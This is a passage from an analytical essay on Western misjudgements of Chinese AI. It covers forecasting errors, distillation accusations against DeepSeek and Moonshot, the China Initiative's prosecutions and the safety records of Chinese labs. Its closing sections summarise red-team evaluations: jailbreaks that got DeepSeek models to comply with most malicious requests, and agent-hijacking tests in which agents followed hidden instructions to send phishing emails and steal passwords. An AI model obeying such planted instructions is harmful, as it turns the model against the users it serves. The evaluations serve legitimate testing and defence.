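In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, accused its members of consistently underestimating China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* lists several of their predictions. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for limits on AI, had said on a podcast about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to develop AGI.

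Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation at the time, when American companies were driving the race. He compared his critic to someone in 2008 mocking a person who had said in 2006 that there was no recession. That is only a partial defence, because a statement about risk concerns the future. By July 2026 anyone could download a Chinese model that was about as good at hacking as the best American models had been in February, and could remove its safeguards. Leahy's prediction was therefore wrong at least about hacking, although he says he has since changed his mind on many things.

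Eva_B was wrong about Chinese companies. Several had the resources to build strong models and say they want AGI. But she may have been right about the party-state, whose interest in AGI is still uncertain.

Garrison Lovely had a better reply, because the post treated his criticism of the US-China Commission as a failed prediction when he had left open the possibility that China was racing. He added that R1 was impressive but had not advanced the frontier, though he thought DeepSeek had probably made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

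Another reader pointed out that many of these predictions were about whether China would build dangerous AGI first, and that almost everyone had expected China to follow quickly. The objection is fair, because a lag of a few months conflicts with the forecast that China cannot keep up, but not with the forecast that China will not lead.

The post's author also made the opposite mistake, writing in the discussion that Chinese companies had "obviously caught up" and were "now in the lead". Yet by December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Someone quoted in the thread even claimed that China had never been appreciably behind in generative AI, including when ChatGPT came out. Epoch's figure of a 14-month lag in 2024 contradicts that.

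The list cannot show that forecasters in general underestimated China, because its author went looking for bad predictions and named only one good one.

### The shock over DeepSeek

Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when news of its model wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The fall could mean that investors had underestimated China, or that they expected cheaper models to reduce demand for chips. In the second case, a cheap American model might have caused a similar fall.

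R1 scores about 139 on Epoch's index, below the 143 of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released the month before. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier cheaply and publish the result, but it did not put China ahead.

At a University of Michigan panel, Tara Fickle, who teaches Asian American studies, said that DeepSeek caused "cognitive dissonance" because it did not fit the old view of China as a place that only manufactures things. Jeff Yang, a writer, argued that Silicon Valley celebrates companies that put new technology into use quickly, but Americans find the same speed frightening in China. Both explanations are plausible, but the panel offered no forecasts from before R1 that would show what people had expected or why.

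Qian thinks many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". In her view, they see that Chinese models score lower but suspect that China has a hidden advantage. On her account, the shock embarrassed people who had dismissed China and made others too ready to believe that it was about to win.

Later journalism has sometimes exaggerated the change. DW wrote in 2026 that China had gone from "up to five years" behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". Epoch has measured no lag longer than 14 months since its data began in 2023. Most of the apparent leap comes from the five-year figure, which may describe an earlier period or be someone's guess.

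### Scoring the direction of errors

The same forecast can overstate China's lag on one measure and understate it on another. Suppose five people predicted in January 2026 how many months the best Chinese model would lag in June. Their forecasts below are invented, but the observed lags are CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. A positive error means the forecaster overstated the lag.

| Forecaster (invented) | Forecast | Error against general ability (6 months) | Error against hacking (4 months) |
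|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +4 | +6 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +3 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| E | 1 | −5 | −3 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 | +1 |

On general ability, the group made China look a month closer than it was, and on hacking, a month further behind. The forecasts, the model and the agency are the same in both columns, so a critic could accuse the group of either bias by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Forecasters can prevent this by naming the measure in advance.

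The mean also understates the size of the errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Regardless of direction, the forecasters missed by an average of three months on general ability. A and B overstated China's lag on both measures, while D and E understated it on both.

The estimates people made of Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index are a small real example. Scaling01 would have guessed 156 to 157, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's followers expected 158 to 159. A formula that converts scores from the Artificial Analysis index gave 158.3. When benchmark results arrived, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5. Measured from the middle of each range, the four estimates were too high by 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 2.8 points, or 2.2 on average. At 14 points a year, they understated China's lag by almost two months.

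This is weak evidence that people who follow Chinese AI overrate it. All four estimates are for one model, so if K3 was unusual, they would all be wrong in the same direction. The calculated score was also preliminary, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, which includes the two lower guesses. A real test would need forecasts of many models over several years.

### Whether stereotypes explain the misses

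If forecasters believed that the Chinese can only copy, they would expect a long lag and be surprised by DeepSeek. They were surprised, but the reasons they gave for their forecasts mostly concern chips and intentions. Eva_B cited resources and interest, and Leahy cited what companies were doing at the time. A stereotype might have influenced them without their mentioning it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The clearest stereotype in the record of past predictions, Smith's argument about docility and data, supported an overestimate of China.

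Uncertainty about export controls explains some of the underestimates without assuming prejudice. In 2023 a forecaster had to guess how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules, how many chips Chinese companies had already bought, and how well engineers could manage with fewer. Someone who expected the controls to work perfectly would have predicted a long lag. That uncertainty remains, and Ahmed's nine-month figure depends partly on whether the newest restrictions hold.

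Many forecasters also knew very little about Chinese laboratories. One participant in the LessWrong discussion remembered thinking that some unknown Chinese company would do something great, but having no idea which or when. Another said that little important AI research had come out of China until a few years earlier. Ding, who read Chinese sources every week, avoided the popular overestimate of 2019, which fits the view that ignorance led to forecasting errors. But not knowing particular companies only partly excuses the forecasters. Gul describes China as having dozens of strong developers, against three leading American ones, and a forecaster can predict the best Chinese score without knowing which developer will achieve it.

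People who underestimate AI progress in general can appear to underestimate China in particular, because they may overestimate how many months behind it is. This can happen even if they underestimate American and Chinese models equally. Suppose a forecaster knows that the best Chinese model is eight points behind and expects progress of seven points a year when the real rate is 14. The forecaster will expect China to need almost 14 months to cover the distance, twice as long as it would at the real rate.

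There are too few dated forecasts to tell how much each cause contributed. Uncertainty about chips and ignorance of Chinese laboratories explain the known underestimates at least as well as prejudice does, and there is some evidence for both in what the forecasters wrote.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give forecasters the past scores, staff numbers and chip supply of an unnamed company, tell half of them that it is Chinese and half that it is South Korean, and ask when it will reach a certain score. Both groups would learn that the company could keep buying the same chips, so export controls would not justify different answers. If the forecasters who were told the company was Chinese expected slower progress, they would be reacting to its nationality. They might have a reason, such as the risk of government interference, so researchers should also ask them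 to explain.

Existing forecasts could also help distinguish the possible causes of error. If the main cause is lack of information, forecasters who read Chinese should make smaller errors. If it is a general underestimate of AI progress, the same forecasters should also have underestimated progress at OpenAI and Google. Errors caused by export controls should be largest around October 2022 and later rule changes, and smaller among people who made separate forecasts for strict and loose enforcement. A stereotype that the Chinese can only copy should lead people to overestimate China's lag even if they judged the chips and the general speed of progress correctly.

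## Theft, copying and original work

Chinese companies have very probably trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and in January 2026 an American court convicted a Chinese engineer of stealing AI secrets from Google. Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model, as its spies do in *AI 2027*. The claim that Chinese progress comes mainly from copying is much harder to support, because Chinese laboratories have invented methods that American developers now use and nobody has measured how much distillation adds to a model.

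### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, who opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned an old one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a count for each company. The totals in the last column come from Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in which Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange.

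| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same behaviour on their platforms. But it has not published the records, and one network of resellers mixed the suspicious requests with those of ordinary customers, so outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic separated them.

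OpenAI has made similar claims. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

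The three American agencies that accused six Chinese companies that month went much further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but not of how much the models gained. They also mistakenly list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. DeepSeek had released R1, one of the two models it supposedly trained this way, in January 2025. It updated both models later, so some of the list may be right, but readers cannot tell which parts.

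### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He cited US government information but did not say what it was, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes other researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

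Xian's reply is good evidence that Fable was not the main source of K3's abilities. It does not rule out a smaller contribution, since a developer can add new data near the end of training and Moonshot might have had access to Fable before its public release. It also does not rule out the use of older versions of Claude. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. K3 may have learned some of this from Claude's answers on the open internet. However, Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers trained them on its step-by-step reasoning. He also concludes that Fable probably had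 no effect on K3.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. In September the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the same of the three agencies' claims and accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil models too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). Neither reply addresses the fake accounts, the most specific part of Anthropic's evidence.

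Still, the complaint about a double standard is partly fair. American AI companies have faced many accusations of training on other people's data without permission. Lambert also writes that companies such as OpenAI have long forbidden customers to train competing models on their outputs, but have taken no action against the small American developers who may have broken the rule. As far as anyone knows, those developers did not run thousands of fraudulent accounts. A French company that ran such accounts would probably also face a lawsuit, but the White House would be very unlikely to call it a national security threat.

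It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. Anthropic has called it "systematic industrial espionage" but has also asked for "a legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests the law is not already clear. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, describes it as a breach of contract. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she adds that it might count as taking trade secrets if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

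### Bender's criticism of OpenAI's threat reports

Journalists' only source for such stories is often the company making the accusation. In June 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that OpenAI had shut down covert operations tied to China and other countries. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that NPR cited only an OpenAI employee and OpenAI's threat reports. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, she argues that such stories help OpenAI lobby against regulation by making China the enemy, and distract from the propagandists' use of OpenAI's product. She also asks who authorised a private company to search its users' conversations for spies.

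Bender is right to criticize NPR's sourcing. Only OpenAI had the full records, so NPR could have asked whether social media companies or independent researchers had seen the same accounts. Her charge that the framing was "extremely Sinophobic" is weaker. She writes that it casts China, "and by extension, all Chinese people", as the enemy, but she quotes nothing from NPR that extends the accusation to Chinese people. The threat reports also covered Russia and Iran, as she mentions.

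Her point about sources also applies to a more serious case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not publish the technical traces that would let other security experts check who was responsible. If Anthropic was right, the case is evidence of Chinese espionage, but it does not help explain how Chinese companies built their own models, because the hackers were using an American model to spy on other targets.

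### Chips, trade secrets and model weights

People who say that China steals its AI often count smuggled chips as theft, although the buyers pay for them. Smuggling breaks American export law and shows that Chinese developers depend on American hardware, but a company that trains on a smuggled chip still has to design the model itself. A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro is among the accused in the case over $2.5 billion worth of allegedly diverted servers. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. Washington did not move against renting chips abroad until November, so the use of servers in Thailand may have been legal.

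The trade-secret case against Linwei Ding is much better established because a court has tested the evidence. Ding copied large amounts of confidential information while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's own AI chips. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 American law against stealing trade secrets. She also mentions an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how it develops its technology, and hackers who took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in 2026. She does not attribute either breach to China.

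None of the thefts that Toner describes involved model weights. A thief would have to copy a file of several terabytes, which she considers difficult but possible. A secret theft is possible, but a forecaster who claims that a Chinese model is based on stolen weights has no public example to cite. Distillation is not such an example, because it cannot reproduce a whole model and the developer still has to do most of the training.

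### What Chinese laboratories have added

Two methods that DeepSeek published are hard to explain as copying. A language model keeps a record of the earlier text as it writes, and this record takes up a lot of expensive memory. With one of the methods, multi-head latent attention (MLA), the model stores a compressed version of the record and recovers what it needs from that. DeepSeek reported that MLA and other changes made the record 93% smaller than in its previous large model.

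The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error. Developers had usually trained a second large model to predict how well the first would do, and rewarded answers that beat the prediction. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several answers the first model gives to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer's advantage is then about +1.7 and each wrong answer's about −0.6, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the right one more likely.

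American developers also build on Chinese work, but people rarely conclude from this that Americans can only copy. Nvidia and the Allen Institute, for example, have trained models with versions of DeepSeek's GRPO. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their methods for outsiders to know whether they use it. Some American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot releases its weights openly, so Thinking Machines had permission and did not need fake accounts.

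The most important inventions behind today's models came from the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with more compute) and reasoning models, all developed at OpenAI and Google. It attributes this to compute and talent, since companies spend most of their compute on experiments and the richest ones can run more of them. Epoch also gives examples of fast imitation unrelated to China. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Fast copying is normal after a breakthrough, once other researchers learn that something is possible.

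### How much distillation contributes

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the best case that distillation matters a great deal. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on distillation unless it was worth the money. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, so it clearly thought the data was valuable.

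This is good evidence that distillation helps, but companies also pay for things that help only a little. CNAS exaggerates the amount of data as well. It claims that a third of the tokens taken from Claude would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek also made less than 1% of the exchanges, not a third.

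Lambert calls DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible, which may understate it. Under his own assumption, DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, or roughly a quarter to more than half of the amount it used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek may not have trained on all of them, though, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of the requests to grade answers.

Most of the disagreement is about which stage of training matters. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on good answers, which an American model can supply cheaply. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from how well its attempts score. Another company's model can help grade these attempts but cannot make them, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used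 To Be* (2026) says distilled data is very useful for getting a model to reason at all but is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor.

According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, to measure the effect of distillation directly. They have neither the model nor the data, and each attempt could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect, because differences between them can have other causes. For example, Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, which may be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about products they can sell.

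Even a perfect experiment might not give a single percentage for how much of a model's gain came from distillation. Suppose a model scores 40 points with neither distilled data nor reinforcement learning, 45 with distilled data alone, 50 with reinforcement learning alone, and 70 with both. Distillation adds 5 points without reinforcement learning and 20 with it, so one could credit it with one-sixth or two-thirds of the 30-point gain.

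Epoch AI has made the most serious attempt to estimate whether distillation could make up for the roughly tenfold advantage in compute that leading American companies have over some Chinese ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller Alibaba model, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. From this and a few similar cases, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch calls the evidence weak, and its estimate of what a company could gain doesn't show how much any Chinese company has gained.

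American companies are making distillation harder, which may soon provide a better test of how much Chinese progress depends on it. Anthropic said in 2026 that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so they may not have lost much. If every leading American company blocked distillers and Chinese models still stayed about six months behind, distillation could not have been the main reason for their progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, and that it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

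A student model can sometimes beat its teacher, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that distillation will keep China permanently behind. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model he believes Anthropic distilled from the larger Opus, was for a time the company's best model. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will overtake American ones this way.

### The China Initiative

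Fear of Chinese theft has also led the US government to investigate individual scientists. Lewis records in *Criminalizing China* that Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018, saying that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "Enough is enough". By June 2020 the FBI had more than 2,000 active investigations linked to the Chinese government.

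The Justice Department wanted to catch people who stole technology for China, and it caught some. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. But prosecutors also charged many academics with failing to disclose Chinese ties, which is not spying. Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced charges over grant applications and a foreign bank account until a court dismissed them all in January 2022. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) opens with his remark, "You're treated like a spy". A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a mistrial. The case against him relied on false evidence, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021).

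In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the 148 people charged under the China Initiative were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open and defendants in China were unlikely ever to stand trial. The 88% figure does not prove prejudice on its own, because the Chinese government may recruit mainly people with family or professional ties to China. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, partly because it had created the impression that prosecutors treated people with Chinese ties differently. Prosecutors were still able to arrest Ding two years later on specific evidence.

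Conviction rates are a better way to look for bias. If prosecutors charge people of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence, more of those cases should fail. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2021 that Andrew Kim, a lawyer, had studied cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 onwards and found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. The sample included 384 individual defendants, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*. Kim inferred their heritage from their names, which will have produced some mistakes. In an earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, he found that the Chinese share of defendants rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards, so the change began well before the China Initiative.

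The investigations also frightened scientists whom nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and many people who think about leaving stay, as did most of the leading AI researchers whom Qian followed. But the United States relies heavily on these scientists, and Zhao (2026) argues in *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans* that such discrimination weakens the country in its competition with China.

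### Why most of the people a screen flags would be innocent

Even an accurate search for spies will mostly find innocent people if spies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 researchers passes secrets to a foreign government, and that a screening programme catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million researchers, 100 pass secrets and the programme catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent researchers, which is 9,999 people. The share of flagged people who are guilty is

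90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

An investigator who concludes from a flag that a researcher is guilty will therefore be wrong more than 99% of the time. Even a 50% chance of guilt requires further evidence that is about 111 times as likely to turn up for a guilty person as for an innocent one. A record of secret files sent abroad might be that strong, but an undeclared visiting post at a Chinese university is not, because many innocent academics have forgotten to declare one.

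Even if the rate of spying for China were ten times higher among researchers with close ties to the country, at 1 in 1,000, the same programme would flag about eleven innocent people for every guilty one.

Chinese heritage would be a far worse screen. If all 100 guilty researchers and 10% of the innocent ones had Chinese heritage, an investigator who flagged everyone with that heritage would catch all 100 but also flag 99,990 innocent researchers.

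## Whether AI built in China would be less safe or more oppressive

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI usually assume that Chinese developers neglect safety and that the party-state would use advanced AI to repress its own people or dominate others. These assumptions need separate evidence, because a laboratory in a free country could still cause a disaster through carelessness, and a laboratory that takes safety seriously could still build effective tools for a secret police.

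The best American companies do more about safety than any leading Chinese company, but some American companies do no better than the Chinese ones. There is strong evidence that the Chinese party-state would use AI for repression at home, because it already does, but much less evidence that it would try to dominate the world.

### Safety at Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies on safety. The grades below come from its *AI Safety Index* (2026). "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe.

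| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
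| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 points and the five American ones 1.78. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between the two national averages, and a French company scored lowest. On current harms, converting each letter grade to its usual point value gives the two countries almost the same average, roughly 1.4 and 1.5. They differ most on risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

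Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy where Kwan Yee Ng works, also found that American models had the best safeguards. In 2025 it tested models from 15 developers in several countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on safeguards. Google's models, though also American, did not reach that standard. Concordia has no obvious reason to favour American companies, which makes the result more convincing.

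Chinese companies do better on safety practices that the law requires. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended practices that Chinese regulations mandate, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. A company deserves little credit for obeying the law, but a binding rule works even if the company's executives do not care about safety. American companies have relied more on voluntary promises, which they can withdraw. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

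Voluntary safety commitments have not worked especially well in China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes two rounds organised by CAICT, a government research institute, and DeepSeek did not join the second. None of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, a set of international safety promises, had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

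The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has done more on safety than most Chinese companies. In 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia and tested models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Under the framework, the developer of a model that crosses a "yellow line" should strengthen its safeguards and limit its use, and should suspend development or deployment if the model crosses a "red line". The framework resembles those of the leading American companies, but it does not bind other Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

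Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, also chairs a national standards group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for runaway AI agents as well as for chatbots that give politically unwelcome answers. A forecaster who counts Chinese "safety" rules therefore has to check which kind each one is. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for assessments in 2026, and these need the same check.

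Most of the rules still concern content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Regulators were more concerned with politically sensitive content than with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged that AGI might escape human control, but ranks the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Many Western researchers would agree with that forecast.

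Several people told the Asia Society that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of compute have less of it for testing. These people want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to make this claim, but it is plausible. A shortage of compute cannot explain all of the gap, since a company does not need more chips to publish a safety plan.

### How the Chinese safety field has changed

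In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted on the LessWrong forum in April 2023, Lao Mein (2023) wrote that AI safety hardly existed as a field in China. Lao Mein, who was living there, knew of only one group in the country doing technical work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The group's founder was paying for everything himself. Lao Mein also dismissed new official AI guidelines as public relations and expected that China would still have no AI safety field in five years if nothing changed.

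Other readers disagreed. One, who had done business in China, thought senior officials were unusually open to technical arguments about risk because many had trained as engineers. Another had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views. Both relied on personal experience, as Lao Mein did.

Two years later Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked the same forum why so many people assumed that AGI controlled by the US government would be better than AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Jackson Wagner replied that readers should first ask which country's laboratories were more likely to build a superintelligence that did what anyone wanted. He asked where China's safety institutes were, and whether any Chinese laboratory had published a detailed safety plan. In response, Mitchell Porter cited a 2024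 Concordia report that counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models. Shanghai AI Lab published its framework three months after the discussion.

Lao Mein's prediction about research therefore looks wrong now, though the Chinese field is still much smaller than the American one. The suspicion of official statements looks more justified. China released an international action plan with detailed safety proposals in July 2025, but Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* noted that it was unclear how they would be implemented.

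### The DeepSeek jailbreak test

The most widely quoted evidence that Chinese models are unsafe comes from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety training. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

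CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that agents using the original R1 tried to send security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

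Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, called CAISI's report a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that CAISI used private tests that nobody else can repeat and left out other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. He also points out that CAISI found no evidence of hidden spying code in DeepSeek's weights, although people online were claiming that the weights contained it. Hartford makes models without safety restrictions, so he has reason to defend developers who put few resources into them.

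CAISI included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hartford says this model is also very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no figures, and CAISI's announcement gives only a combined result for the American models. Private tests also have an advantage, because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

Hartford's point about the politics is stronger. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". If CAISI had found the same weakness in a Mistral model, Lutnick would probably not have called it adversary AI. His language does not make the 94% figure wrong, but the choice of models leaves open whether DeepSeek's problem was specific to Chinese developers or common among developers that spend little on safeguards.

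CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its online service. The result is therefore more relevant to the many businesses that use open-weight models this way than to people who use DeepSeek's own service.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) filled part of that gap. The three researchers, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. Under three kinds of attack, it complied with 98% to 100% of requests about subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One attack was a prompt posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek's weakness therefore persisted in the newer model and was not just a result of how CAISI had run its test.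 The researchers report no results for American models under the same attacks, so their study cannot show how large the difference between the countries is.

### Results for newer Chinese models

In July 2026 CAISI got very different results from GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The public hijacking attacks all failed too, but when CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for less time than the closed American models did.

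GLM-5.2 did less well on other tests. It never refused to continue in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, though none of the requests were openly malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

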